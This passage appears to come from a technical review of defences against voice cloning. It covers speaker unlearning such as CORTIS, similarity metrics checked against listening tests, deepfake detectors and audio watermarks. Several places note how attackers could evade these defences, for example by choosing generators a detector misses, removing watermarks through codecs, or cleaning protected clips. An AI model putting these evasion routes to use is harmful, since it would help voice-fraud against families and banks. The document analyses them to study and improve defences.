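A model that stops imitating one forget speaker might start imitating another. To check for this, Lertpetchpun and colleagues devised *Forget Set Similarity* (FSSIM), which compares each clone with the forget speakers other than the one whose clip produced it. For a clone u made from speaker i's clip, the stricter version, Max-FSSIM, takes the highest similarity to any of the others:

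max over j ≠ i of SIM(E(u), ē_j)

Here E(u) is the clone's embedding and ē_j is the average embedding of speaker j. The reported score is the mean over all clones.

Max-FSSIM was 0.91 for every method with 15 speakers from the training data, and 0.91–0.95 with 100. Perfect filtering scored 0.91 and 0.94, the same as the original model, even though its output imitates a retain speaker and uses nothing from any forget speaker's clip. Lertpetchpun and colleagues conclude that identities still leak in the worst case, but the perfect filtering result means that an ordinary voice gets 0.91 when the test scores it against its closest match among 14 other people.

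Two features of the test raise the score. The closest of 99 people is usually closer than the closest of 14, regardless of the model. Averaging a speaker's embeddings also cancels the differences between individual recordings, so a clone tends to be closer to the average than to a single clip. The 0.91 is therefore not directly comparable with the 0.87 that a normal clone scores against its own reference clip, or with the verifier's suggested threshold of 0.86.

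Max-FSSIM is still useful if researchers compare it with the score for perfect filtering. A model that turned forget speakers into one another should score higher than perfect filtering, but the retrained models scored at most 0.01 higher. A much lower score isn't necessarily good either. The lowest, 0.81, came from the test on unseen speakers with the 18% word error rate, so damaged speech probably explains part of the drop.

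### Requests that arrive one at a time

Removing speakers one after another is harder than removing them together. When Kim and colleagues removed speakers in sequence with Teacher-Guided Unlearning in their 2026 follow-up, the second removal brought back the first speaker's voice, with a similarity of 0.612. After a third removal, the second speaker's voice returned too.

Kim and colleagues call this *catastrophic re-learning* and attribute it to the training examples that protect retain speakers. These examples train the model to copy the voice in any clip it is given. During the second removal, no examples train the model to keep making an exception for the first speaker, so it starts copying that speaker's voice again.

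Limiting how much the model changes didn't prevent this. A penalty on large changes to the weights left similarity to the first speaker at 0.638 after three removals, and updating only the 30% of weights most relevant to each new speaker left it at 0.553. Sample-Guided Unlearning kept all three voices suppressed, but retain similarity fell to 0.315, so the model could no longer clone most people properly.

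### How CORTIS protects earlier removals

Kim and colleagues' solution, *Cumulative Orthogonal Identity Suppression* (CORTIS), adds two restrictions to Teacher-Guided Unlearning. The first is a mask that decides which weights may change. For each weight, CORTIS estimates the *Fisher information* F, which is the average squared gradient of the loss and measures how strongly the loss responds to that weight. It then computes

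score = (F_new + ε) / (max(F_retain, F₁, …, Fₙ) + ε)

where F_new is the value for the person now being removed, F_retain is the value for retain speakers, F₁ to Fₙ are the values for people removed earlier, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. CORTIS trains the 30% of weights with the highest scores and freezes the rest.

Suppose one weight has a value of 6 for the new speaker and 3 for retain speakers, while another has 4 and 0.5. Ignoring ε, their scores are 2 and 8. CORTIS ranks the second weight higher because changing it should do less damage to the retain speakers' voices, even though the first matters more for the new speaker.

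The mask doesn't control the direction in which the weights move, so CORTIS adds an *orthogonal projection*. During each removal, it saves the gradient at regular intervals and extracts the main directions of change, 40 in the principal experiment. In later removals, it subtracts any movement along those directions from each update δ:

δ ← δ − U Uᵀ δ

The columns of U are the protected directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Suppose a model has only two weights, and the first removal moved them along (1, 0). If a later update is (3, 4), CORTIS changes it to (0, 4). The model can still learn to suppress the new speaker, but it can't move back along (1, 0), the direction that suppressed the first speaker.

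The table shows similarities after one removal and after three, with the original model for comparison.

| Method | Retain speakers, after one | Retain speakers, after three | First forget speaker, after one | First, after three | Second, after three | Third, after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.649 | 0.649 | 0.721 | 0.721 | 0.674 | 0.866 |
| Sample-Guided Unlearning | 0.479 | 0.315 | 0.165 | 0.233 | 0.101 | 0.192 |
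| Teacher-Guided Unlearning | 0.624 | 0.582 | 0.164 | 0.603 | 0.546 | 0.180 |
| CORTIS | 0.602 | 0.557 | 0.162 | 0.172 | 0.148 | 0.124 |

The projection was necessary because, with the mask alone, similarity after three removals rose to 0.334 for the first speaker and 0.397 for the second, both above Kim and colleagues' limit of 0.32 for successful forgetting.

CORTIS also kept all five voices suppressed in a longer test, with similarities between 0.033 and 0.178 after the fifth removal, but the spillover grew. Retain similarity was 0.557 after three removals, 14% below the original model, and 0.527 after five, 19% below it. That is about the same loss as Sample-Guided Unlearning caused when it removed ten speakers at once. Kim and colleagues describe the decline as nearly flat, and it paused between the second and fourth removals. At its average pace since the first removal, however, retain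 similarity would drop below their limit of 0.46 after about nine removals. Five removals are too few to predict this reliably, but they give little reason to expect that CORTIS could handle hundreds.

The results also vary in ways that are hard to explain. After three removals, retain similarity was 0.568 when CORTIS protected 20 directions per speaker, 0.476 with 30 and 0.557 with 40. Protecting more directions should leave the model less freedom, so any change in retain similarity should be a steady fall. The dip at 30 may be chance, in which case small differences between the methods mean little.

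CORTIS merges the protected directions into a set of fixed size so that later removals don't become slower. With enough removal requests, some older directions would have to drop out of the set, and those speakers' voices might return.

The five speakers were also an easy group. No two of their average embeddings had a similarity above 0.233, so all five sounded quite different. The experiment doesn't show what happens when two people with similar voices opt out a year apart.

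CORTIS is much faster than Teacher-Guided Unlearning. Its third removal took 3.5 hours on two high-end graphics cards, compared with 29 hours for Teacher-Guided Unlearning. Running Teacher-Guided Unlearning again on all three speakers would have taken 87.5 hours and required the provider to keep everyone's recordings.

### Can a provider delete the recordings and keep the block?

Kim and colleagues designed CORTIS to avoid the "data retention paradox". The provider deletes each person's recordings after removing the voice, and later removals don't need them.

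But CORTIS does keep the Fisher values and protected directions computed from them. Kim and colleagues rejected a rival method partly because it keeps a separate set of model weights for each removed person, derived from that person's recordings. The same objection applies to CORTIS, though less strongly. The stored values are far less revealing than a recording, but Kim and colleagues didn't test whether someone could use them to identify a person or reconstruct a voice.

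Checking that a block still works also requires recordings. Kim and colleagues used test recordings of the earlier speakers, but a provider that followed their deletion rule would no longer have these. The provider could ask the person for a new clip from time to time, or let people test their own voices. Either way, people who wanted nothing more to do with the company would have to keep dealing with it.

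A provider that blocks voices with Lee and colleagues' TruS has to keep a sample of each one, much as companies usually keep the numbers of people who opt out of marketing calls on a do-not-call list. A voice is more sensitive than a phone number because its owner can't replace it after a leak. The provider could let people choose between this block and deletion alone, which leaves the model able to imitate them.

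### Does the block spread to similar voices?

Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing ten speakers harmed people who sounded like them. They selected clips of the remaining speakers that had a similarity above 0.40 to at least one clip of a removed speaker. The original model cloned these voices with an average similarity of 0.637. Teacher-Guided Unlearning lowered this to 0.622, a loss no greater than that for all remaining speakers. Sample-Guided Unlearning lowered it to 0.411, a loss of 35%, compared with 19% for all remaining speakers.

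They also checked whether each retain clip's similarity to the nearest forget speaker's clip correlated with the quality of the clone that Teacher-Guided Unlearning produced. If the model had treated similar voices as forgotten ones, clips closer to a forget speaker should have produced worse clones. Instead, they tended to produce slightly better ones, though the correlation was weak (0.14).

These results are reassuring for people who sound somewhat alike. But a similarity of 0.40 is well below 0.66, the average for two recordings of the same person, and a twin could score much closer to 0.66. The paper doesn't report how many clips scored far above 0.40, so we can learn little from the test about the hardest cases.

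A block that spares similar voices may also miss the person it should protect. People sound different when they are ill, excited or on a bad phone line, and a model has to recognise a voice in all these conditions to block it. The wider the range it covers, the more likely it is to include other people. Because the tests used only audiobooks, the model may have learned a range so narrow that it would exclude a speaker's twin but also miss the speaker's own voicemail.

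### Twins, relatives and impressionists

Research on speaker verification gives some idea of how hard it would be to separate relatives. *Kinship Verification Using Voice* (Mishra and Kinnunen, 2026) tested three verifiers on recordings of celebrities and their relatives. The best verifier's equal error rate was 5.3% for unrelated speakers and 9.8% for relatives. Same-sex pairs, such as two sisters or two brothers, were harder to tell apart than a brother and sister.

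Identical twins are harder still. *Audio-Visual Kinship Verification* (2019) describes a study of 49 pairs in which the error rate on short recordings rose from 2.8% for all speakers to 10.5% for twins. *Exploring the performance of automatic speaker recognition using twin speech* (Cavalcanti, da Silva and colleagues, 2024) puts the twins' error rate in that study at about 10% with roughly five seconds of speech and 5% with longer recordings. Cavalcanti and colleagues also tested a newer verifier, ECAPA-TDNN, on ten pairs of Brazilian twins. It still had difficulty telling twins apart, although some pairs were much harder than others and longer recordings helped. Clips given to cloning models are often only a few seconds long, which makes mistakes more likely.

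These errors could harm both people who opt out and people who sound like them. Suppose one twin is losing her speech to illness and wants a synthetic copy of her voice, while her sister, a radio presenter, has opted out. If the model can't tell them apart, the block also prevents it from copying the first twin's voice. If it can tell them apart, a scammer can clone the first twin from her home videos and use the result to impersonate the presenter, whose listeners probably wouldn't notice the difference. Opting out therefore protects a person less if someone with a very similar voice has recordings online.

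Impressionists may fool people without fooling a machine. Sholokhov and colleagues call human mimicry an inconsistent way to deceive speaker verification systems, since nobody knows exactly which features of a voice these systems rely on. They describe an earlier experiment in which volunteers tried to pass as the speaker most similar to them out of more than 7,000, and none succeeded. A retrained model might likewise treat an impression of a blocked politician as the impressionist's own voice and clone it. If the model also copied the rhythm and accent, listeners might mistake the result for the politician. But if the model blocked the clip, comedians couldn't use it to clone their own impressions.

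### Whose claim should prevail?

A US lawsuit shows how two people can have a claim to nearly the same voice. In *Greene v. Google* (2026), the radio and podcast host David Greene accuses Google of copying his voice for NotebookLM, which generates spoken discussions of documents. According to Android Authority (2026), Google calls the suit baseless and says it recorded a paid professional actor. If that is true, blocking every voice that sounds like Greene's could also stop the actor from cloning his own voice.

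Copyright can't settle the matter because it covers recordings but not voices. Loeb & Loeb's *Greene v. Google LLC* (2026) reports that a federal district court sent the case back to a California state court for this reason. The ruling did not decide whether Google had copied Greene.

Weintraub Tobin's *The Sound of a Lawsuit* (2026) identifies earlier lawsuits by the singers Bette Midler and Tom Waits as the cases that shape the legal standard for imitation. Midler sued over a Ford commercial in which another singer deliberately imitated her. Those cases concerned deliberate commercial imitation of famous voices, so they don't give a famous person control over everyone who naturally sounds similar. A cloning model can't distinguish deliberate imitation from natural similarity, because the audio it receives doesn't show why the user chose it.

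The argument for favouring the person who opted out is that missing a clone can do more harm than blocking a customer by mistake. The blocked customer can usually go elsewhere, while a missed clone could cost a family its savings. However, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that protecting one person could deprive others with similar voices of a useful technology. This would be a severe loss for someone who is losing the ability to speak. Giving priority to whoever opts out first would also be arbitrary, and as the list grew, everyone else would have fewer voices they could use.

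People should be able to clone their own voices even if they sound like someone who has opted out, because a right not to be imitated doesn't require control over similar voices. A hosted service could block a clip that might be of an opted-out speaker, then lift the block once the customer proved their identity and recorded a consent statement. Checking identity matters most for twins, since either twin could record the statement and pass a voice comparison. This solution depends on an operator who can make exceptions. If a developer builds the block into published weights, a person blocked by mistake has nobody to appeal to.

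## Do similarity scores agree with what listeners hear?

Protective perturbations work because a change to a recording can alter a speaker encoder's output without altering the voice a listener hears. Yet researchers mostly evaluate both these perturbations and speaker unlearning with a verifier, which itself contains a speaker encoder. Only some also ask people to listen.

### What a score means

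Kim and colleagues (2025) calibrated their verifier by scoring 100 random pairs of audiobook recordings by the same person and 100 pairs by different people. The same-person pairs averaged 0.66, with the middle half between 0.57 and 0.76. The different-person pairs averaged 0.09, with the middle half between 0.02 and 0.17.

With these figures, we can express a fall in similarity as a share of the distance to a stranger's voice. Teacher-Guided Unlearning lowered the score for forget speakers from 0.708 to 0.169, so it covered

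(0.708 − 0.169) / (0.708 − 0.09) = 0.539 / 0.618 ≈ 87%

of that distance. The remaining 13% is not the chance that a clone still works. Nor does each part of the fall count equally. By the limits in the 2026 follow-up by Kim and colleagues, same-person pairs score at least 0.46 and pairs of strangers at most 0.32. A clone that starts at 0.708 therefore has to cover 40% of the distance before it leaves the same-person range, and 63% before it enters the range for strangers.

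Lertpetchpun and colleagues used a verifier with a threshold of 0.86, on which unrelated voices score about 0.63. That score would be a good match on Kim and colleagues' scale, although both verifiers build on the same speech model, WavLM. Lertpetchpun and colleagues' teacher-guided method lowered similarity by only 0.11 for one speaker the model was meant to forget, but that was 44% of the way to an unrelated voice's score.

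Strangers can score this high if all of a verifier's embeddings have a large part in common. Suppose each embedding has length 1 and consists of a shared part *c* and an individual part *u*, at right angles to each other. If the individual parts of two strangers are also at right angles, then

SIM = (c + u₁) · (c + u₂) = ‖c‖²

If the component shared by all speaker embeddings makes up 63% of their squared length, two different speakers score 0.63 even if their individual components have nothing in common. Subtracting the average embedding before computing the cosine would remove much of this offset.

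### Averages, pass rates and AUC

A bank accepts or rejects each caller at a threshold, so the *pass rate*, the share of clones that score above the threshold, measures this risk better than the average score does. Fan and colleagues used two verifiers. For the first, they used the software's default threshold of 0.25. The second had no default, so they set its threshold at 0.697, where it wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected speakers at the same rate. Despite the different thresholds, the two verifiers separated real speakers about equally well, with equal error rates of 1.8% and 1.6%.

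A few clones can be good even when the average score is low. Suppose a forget speaker's clones average 0.17 with a standard deviation of 0.08, close to the figures Kim and colleagues (2026) report for the first speaker CORTIS removed. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 3% of the clones score above 0.32, the upper limit for strangers, but only about one in 7,000 reaches 0.46. An attacker would therefore gain little by making many clones and keeping the best. If the average were 0.35 with the same spread, about one clone in twelve would reach 0.46.

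AUC compares retain and forget speakers without a threshold. Suppose three clones of retain speakers score 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, and two clones of forget speakers score 0.65 and 0.50. The retain speaker's clone scores higher in five of the six retain–forget pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Stretching or shifting the verifier's scale would not change the AUC, which is useful when scales differ so much.

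But AUC doesn't show whether anyone is safe from being cloned. If every retain clone scored above 0.65 and every forget clone scored between 0.50 and 0.60, the AUC would be a perfect 1, even though all the forget clones would still be in the same-person range on Kim and colleagues' verifier.

### Does spk-ZRF measure randomness?

Kim and colleagues (2025) compute spk-ZRF (speaker-Zero Retrain Forgetting), their measure of randomness, by comparing pairs of generated recordings. For each test sentence, they generate speech from the speaker's clip with the unlearned model, and speech in a random voice with the original model, which receives only the text. A verifier computes an embedding of each. The softmax function then turns each embedding into a list of positive numbers that add up to 1, which gives two distributions P and Q. The score is

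spk-ZRF = 1 − average of JSD(P, Q)

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when the distributions are identical. A score near 1 therefore means the model's voices are close to the random ones.

For forget speakers, the original model scored 0.846 and Teacher-Guided Unlearning 0.871, a gain of 0.025. But the original model scored 0.857 for retain speakers, whose voices it copies well, so switching to another group of people changed the score by 0.011, almost half as much as unlearning did. The differences between methods are statistically significant, which makes chance an unlikely explanation but doesn't show that they are large. To find the highest score we could expect, researchers would have to compare one set of random voices with another. A result of about 0.87 would mean that Teacher-Guided Unlearning had achieved nearly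 all of the possible gain, while 0.95 would mean that most of it remained.

A more basic problem is that spk-ZRF compares each output with a random voice but never compares the outputs with one another. Suppose a single number describes a voice, and random voices are −1 or +1 with equal probability. The squared difference between two random voices is 0 or 4 with equal probability, so it averages 2. If a model always used the voice 0, its squared difference from every random voice would be 1. It would look closer to random than a model that chose voices at random, although its output never varied. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures distance differently, but it could reward an average voice in the same way.

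Noise can also distort the score. Divergence maximisation had the lowest spk-ZRF for forget speakers, 0.810, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign of consistent output. But its output was largely unintelligible, so it may have scored low because noise is unlike any voice. A more direct test would be to generate speech from the same clip many times, measure how much the voices differ, and repeat this without a clip.

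### When the judge resembles the surrogate

An evaluation is circular when researchers optimise a defence against one speaker encoder and judge it with a related one. The optimisation changes the features the first encoder responds to. If the second encoder responds to the same features, its scores will show a large change in the voice, even if a listener would hear a small one.

Similarity scores are most likely to mislead when researchers score the protected recording itself, because the perturbation is still in it. A low score then shows that the perturbation misleads encoders, as intended, but is little evidence of how the voice sounds. Scoring the clone is safer because the cloning model generates new audio, which probably lacks most of the perturbation's fine pattern. But the clone's voice still depends on the features that the optimisation changed.

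AntiFake may be an example, because Yu and colleagues optimised it against four encoders, including GE2E, and Fan and colleagues later tested it partly with Resemblyzer, an encoder of the same type. None of the SV2TTS clones made from recordings protected with AntiFake passed Resemblyzer, while 1.9% passed the other verifier. But across all six cloning models the pass rates were 16% and 15%, so there is no sign that using a related verifier made AntiFake look better. The choice of verifier mattered much more in the RoVo experiments, after an enhancer had cleaned the AntiFake recordings.

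Circularity is less of a problem for Teacher-Guided Unlearning because its training uses no speaker encoder. For perturbations, researchers can reduce the problem by scoring similarity with a model whose design and training data differ from those of the surrogates, but the models may still share features. Only listening tests can show whether the voice has audibly changed.

### When bad sound looks like protection

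Damage to the speech can also lower the similarity score. In Lertpetchpun and colleagues' test with one forget speaker outside the training data, their encoder-guided method with triplet loss reached an almost perfect AUC of 0.99. It lowered similarity from 0.85 to 0.44, which by the calculation above is 171% of the distance to an unrelated voice, which scored 0.61. A share well above 100% is a warning sign, because another real voice would not normally score that low. The speech had a predicted quality of 2.3 out of 5, compared with 4.3 for the original model, and the recogniser got 9% of the words wrong.

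If a clone keeps the voice but adds hiss or distortion, a speaker verifier may reject it while a relative still recognises the speaker, just as people often recognise a friend on a crackling phone line. Word error rates and quality scores can show the damage, but not whether the voice is still recognisable. To check whether noise alone could explain the clone's low score, researchers could add similar noise to a genuine recording of the speaker and score it with the same verifier. If that score fell as far as the clone's, the clone's low score would not be evidence that the voice had changed.

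### What listeners heard

Kim and colleagues (2025) ran the main listening test of speaker unlearning. Their 25 listeners were aged 20 to 45, had no expertise in audio and used the same equipment in a quiet room. They rated how similar two recordings sounded, from 1 (not similar at all) to 5 (very similar). The table shows their ratings beside the verifier's scores.

| Speech compared with a speaker's recording | Verifier, retain speakers | Listeners, retain | Verifier, forget speakers | Listeners, forget |
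|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone from the original model | 0.649 | 4.47 | 0.708 | 4.44 |
| Clone after Sample-Guided Unlearning | 0.523 | 3.12 | 0.194 | 1.45 |
| Clone after Teacher-Guided Unlearning | 0.631 | 4.67 | 0.169 | 1.28 |
| Another real recording of the speaker | 0.66 | 3.70 | – | 3.89 |

Listeners' ratings confirmed the large changes in similarity scores. Teacher-Guided Unlearning lowered the similarity rating for forget speakers from 4.44 to 1.28, near the bottom of the scale. Listeners also noticed that Sample-Guided Unlearning affected retain speakers, whose clones sounded only moderately similar to the originals.

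However, real recordings scored lower than the original model's clones, probably because listeners were told to consider speaking style, acoustic conditions and background noise as well as the speaker. A clone can copy the sound of the room and microphone from its reference clip, while another real recording may come from a different day and place. Part of the fall to 1.28 may therefore reflect a change in recording conditions. Asking only whether the same person was speaking would have given a clearer result.

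The listeners also compared sound quality on a scale from −3 to 3. For forget speakers, they rated speech from Teacher-Guided Unlearning 0.45 points below the original model's, while the difference for retain speakers was 0.02. Word error rates were hardly worse for either group, so they did not reflect the lower sound quality of the replacement voices.

For protective perturbations, Fan and colleagues asked 20 people to compare 40 pairs of recordings each. Each pair had a speaker's original recording and a clone made from a clean, protected or purified clip. Listeners answered "same" or "different" and said whether they were certain. Purification made the clones sound more like the speaker, and Fan and colleagues' own purifier did better than earlier ones, which agrees with the verifiers' results. But the 800 answers were spread across three defences, six cloning models and several purifiers,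 so they show little about any one combination.

AntiFake's user study tested usability with 24 participants, so it doesn't show whether a clone would fool anyone. However, after the optimisation, AntiFake does play each user a clone made from their protected recording. If the clone still sounds too much like them, they can continue the optimisation or restart it with different settings. A friend might be a better judge, since many people find recordings of their own voice unfamiliar.

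The best evidence on how well people match a clone to its original comes from a study that didn't test any defence. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) recorded 220 people and used ElevenLabs to clone each voice from two of that person's recordings. They then played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both, without mentioning that some voices might be synthetic. The two clips in each pair had different words.

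| Pair | Median share of "same person" answers |
|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 83.3% |
| Real recordings of two people with similar voices | 11.1% |
| A real recording and a clone of somebody else | 3.6% |

To create pairs of similar voices, Barrington and colleagues matched each speaker with the person whose embedding was closest. These pairs had an average similarity of 0.6 on the study's encoder, but listeners usually heard two different people. An encoder can therefore give similar embeddings to two voices that people can usually tell apart.

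A test of a defence could use the same design. If listeners accepted 83% of clones made from unprotected clips, a fully effective defence should reduce that rate to near the rate for clones of somebody else. The pairs of real recordings would show whether listeners were inclined to answer "same" or "different" regardless of what they heard.

### Who has not been tested

Kim and colleagues' listeners sat in a quiet room, and Barrington and colleagues' took part online with their own equipment. The listeners generally didn't know the speakers, and the tests didn't include relatives' voices or telephone calls.

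Relatives might do better or worse than strangers. A mother knows how her daughter pauses and pronounces particular words, so she may notice errors that a stranger would miss. But a stranger in a listening test can compare two recordings directly, while the mother has to rely on memory. She may also be frightened and expect to hear her daughter because the caller has said so. Barrington and colleagues point out that their participants gave the voices their full attention, and that less attentive listeners are more likely to be fooled.

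Telephones remove high frequencies that might otherwise reveal a synthetic voice or make a poor clone sound unlike its target. A defence that seems effective in a quiet room could therefore be less effective on a call. No listening test described here measures this.

Listeners may also rely on features that a perturbation leaves intact. When Barrington and colleagues asked participants how they had decided whether two voices matched, inflection and accent were among the most common answers. With a model such as CosyVoice 2, a perturbation that changed only the speaker embedding might alter the timbre enough for a verifier to reject the cloned voice, but the clone might still have the speaker's familiar way of speaking.

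### Which measure suits which harm?

For fraud against a bank, the most useful measure is the share of clones that pass the bank's own verifier, at its threshold and over a telephone line. How the clone sounds to people matters little if no employee listens. Researchers should also account for repeated attempts. If 3% of clones pass and the bank allows three independent tries, the attacker's chance of success is about 9%. When the bank's verifier is unavailable, pass rates on several unrelated verifiers are a better guide than the average similarity score from one.

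To test whether a cloned voice would fool a family member on the phone, researchers would need relatives as listeners. With everyone's consent, they could play a mix of real recordings, ordinary clones and clones made after protection over a phone line and ask who is speaking. They should not tell listeners beforehand that some voices are synthetic. The test could not reproduce the panic of a kidnapping call, so it might underestimate how often people are deceived. Until someone runs it, the closest substitute is asking strangers whether two recordings are of the same speaker.

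Whether a clone deceives the public depends on whether people recognise the supposed speaker and whether they believe the recording is real. Barrington and colleagues recount that in January 2024, tens of thousands of voters received a robocall in which a cloned voice of President Biden told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Researchers could test a defence against such cloning by playing clones to people who know the politician from broadcasts and counting how many identify the politician without being given a name. Even a small share matters when a message reaches tens of thousands of people.

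Barrington and colleagues asked 300 other listeners whether single clips were real or AI-generated. They were right about 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones, where guessing would give 50%. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people perceive synthetic voices as more human than real ones, an effect known from AI-generated faces, and did not find it. Teaching people to hear the difference may not be easy. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026) reports that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic speech but did not make their answers more accurate.

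A defence that makes clones sound rough might help by making them less believable. But an attacker could present a rough clone as a secretly recorded phone call, which listeners would expect to sound bad. Quality ratings therefore need to come from people who have heard the attacker's cover story.

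## When do detection and watermarking do better than prevention?

If unlearning and perturbation fail to prevent a clone, someone may still be able to tell that the speech is synthetic. *Passive detection* looks for traces that speech synthesis leaves in the sound. With *watermarking*, the generator hides a mark in its output that a matching detector can read. As Xu points out, both work only after an attack has occurred. That can still be early enough to help, since Del Mastro spent five hours following the fake kidnapper's orders.

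### Looking for traces of synthesis

A passive detector is a network trained on real and synthetic recordings to recognize the traces that speech generators leave. These traces can be small breaks in the timing of sound waves or slight distortions of the voice's resonances. Many detectors start from a large model that has learned general features of speech, such as XLS-R, and add a classifier that scores each recording. A detector needs no cooperation from the speaker or the developer, but it learns the traces of the generators in its training data, and other generators may leave different ones.

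Jin and colleagues tested nine detectors on 300 real recordings and 300 clones from each model. They measured each detector's equal error rate in telling clones from real speech, where guessing gives 50%. The table shows some of the models.

| Cloning model | Median error of nine detectors | Best detector | Worst detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| OZSpeech | 0.7% | 0% | 13.7% |
| FishSpeech | 8.0% | 4.7% | 18.3% |
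| Fish Audio S2 (newer) | 4.3% | 1.0% | 11.7% |
| F5-TTS | 12.3% | 1.3% | 80.3% |
| MOSS-TTSD v0.7 | 37.0% | 20.7% | 49.3% |
| MOSS-TTS v1.5 (newer) | 7.7% | 1.7% | 20.7% |
| CosyVoice 2 | 34.0% | 26.3% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-TTS | 41.3% | 25.7% | 49.3% |

Even the best detector was wrong about a quarter of the time on Qwen3-TTS. On F5-TTS, one detector was nearly perfect, while another mostly rated the clones as more genuine than the real recordings. An attacker who knows which detector a bank uses can therefore look for a model whose clones it misses.

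However, better clones aren't always harder to detect. Fish Audio S2 and MOSS-TTS v1.5 copy voices more closely than FishSpeech and MOSS-TTSD, and protective perturbations hinder them less, but the detectors caught their clones more easily. Detection may therefore still work on some models that perturbations no longer stop.

These error rates only roughly indicate how well the detectors would perform on real fraud. Jin and colleagues caution that the detectors may have responded to recording conditions or to the type of text. Two-thirds of the clones read robocall scripts, while the real speakers read ordinary sentences. In a related test, clones of the robocall scripts lasted about 22–42 seconds and clones of the ordinary sentences 2–6 seconds, so the detectors may also have identified some clones by their length.

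Other tests confirm that detectors do worse on unfamiliar generators. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026), a detector's equal error rate rose from 0.83% on familiar generators to 24.84% on eight new ones. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) reports a "generalization collapse" in some specialised detectors under adverse conditions. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech Models* (2026) describes a similar drop in performance on fakes that circulated on social media in 2024.

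Some detectors generalise to speech models they were not trained on. *SNAP* (2026) reduces the influence of the speaker's identity so that the detector relies on traces of synthesis, and reports strong results on CosyVoice 2 and F5-TTS, which were not in its training data. Two models are too few to show that it would work on future ones. Ali, Adupa and colleagues (2026), in *A SUPERB-Style Benchmark of Self-Supervised Speech Models for Audio Deepfake Detection*, compared 20 speech models as the basis for detectors. Large models such as XLS-R and WavLM did best and still performed well when the sound quality was poor.

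A detector's usefulness also depends on how common fakes are. Suppose one call in 10,000 uses a cloned voice, and a detector is wrong 1% of the time on both real and cloned speech. In a million calls, it catches 99 of the 100 clones but also flags about 10,000 genuine callers, so only about 1% of its warnings are correct. If a fact-checker uses the same detector on suspicious clips, half of which are fake, 99% of its warnings are correct.

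### Hiding a mark in the output

AudioSeal, a watermarking system from Meta, uses two networks trained together. One adds a faint signal to the speech, and the other scores every sample of a recording for whether that signal is present. AudioSeal can therefore locate a few synthetic words inside a real recording. WavMark instead hides a message together with a pattern that helps the detector find it (*The Vulnerability of Neural Audio Watermarks under Speech Enhancement*, 2026).

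When a watermark carries a message, the risk of a false match can be calculated. If unmarked audio yields random bits, it has a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching all of a 16-bit message. Allowing two wrong bits helps a detector find marks damaged by compression, but raises the chance of a false match to about 1 in 480.

*SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (Wen, Innuganti and colleagues, 2025) tested nine watermarks against 22 kinds of removal attack in 109 configurations, and none survived them all. Later benchmarks have found that watermarks are particularly vulnerable to neural codecs, because the codec's tokens may leave out the mark. With *CochlearMark* (2026), the share of marks still detectable fell from 87% to 20% when the codec's bit rate dropped from 24 to 6 kilobits per second.

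Some published watermarking results may also be too favourable. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) notes that its codec tests lined up each processed recording with the original before reading the mark, but someone checking a suspicious clip doesn't have the original.

Developers are making watermarks more robust. Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, found that training a watermark against two low-bitrate codecs also helped it survive codecs not used in training. Chernin and Fetaya (2026), in *CRAW*, combine similar training with an error-correcting code. *DuraMark* (2026) encodes the watermark in how long parts of the speech last, instead of adding a faint signal afterwards. A codec has to preserve timing for the speech to sound right, and DuraMark's detection rate stayed above 95% in tests with neural codecs and vocoders.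 In all three cases, the developers tested their own methods and chose the attacks.

A robust watermark helps only if the generator adds it. Chatterbox, an open model from Resemble AI, watermarks every clip by default, but Müller and Debus (2026) turned off any built-in watermarking when they generated speech with Chatterbox and five other open models for *The Watermark Shortcut*. A missing watermark is therefore no evidence that a voice is real.

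### The four defences compared

| | Passive detection | Watermarking by the generator | Speaker unlearning | Protective perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | A platform, phone company, bank or recipient | The developer, and whoever checks the audio | The developer, usually after a request | The speaker or a platform, before publication |
| When it acts | After cloning, but possibly before the harm | After cloning, but possibly before the harm | Before the harm | Before the harm |
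| What the recipient must do | Run a detector and act on an uncertain score | Run the detector that matches the mark | Nothing | Nothing |
| Are open-weights models covered? | Yes, with very uneven accuracy | Only while the user leaves the marking on | Barely, since older versions and other models remain available | Yes, if the perturbation works on that model |
| What an adapting attacker can do | Choose a generator that the detector misses | Remove the mark or use an unmarked model | Use another model or train the voice back in | Clean the clip, find an unprotected one or wait for a better model |

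Detection and watermarking don't require the speaker to have taken precautions, so they can help people whose clean recordings are already online. But someone has to check the audio, whereas the two preventive defences don't require the recipient to do anything. This matters most when the recipient is a frightened parent, who may not think to check.

### A call to a relative

Suppose again that a stranger clones the teacher's voice and calls her father. A perturbation helps only if the stranger uses a protected clip and doesn't remove the perturbation. Unlearning helps only if the teacher opted out and the stranger uses a service that honours her request. A watermark helps only if the stranger uses a generator that marks its output, the mark survives the phone line, and her father's phone can detect it.

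Passive detection is the only one of the four defenses that doesn't depend on an earlier choice by the teacher or the developer. But most detectors need a complete recording, and *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech Models* describes streaming audio as understudied. A warning after thirty seconds would come before most bank transfers, but nearly all warnings would be false because cloned calls are so rare compared with genuine ones. False alarms could do less harm if the phone didn't block the call but advised the father to call his daughter back.

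*CallShield* (2026) takes the opposite approach, watermarking genuine callers' live speech so that the other phone can authenticate them. It marks the speech in short segments, using a watermark designed for the narrow frequency range of telephone lines. This doesn't depend on which voice generator a scammer uses, but both phones need the software. A genuine caller using a borrowed phone would also fail the check, and scammers often claim to have lost their phone.

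### A fake clip of a politician

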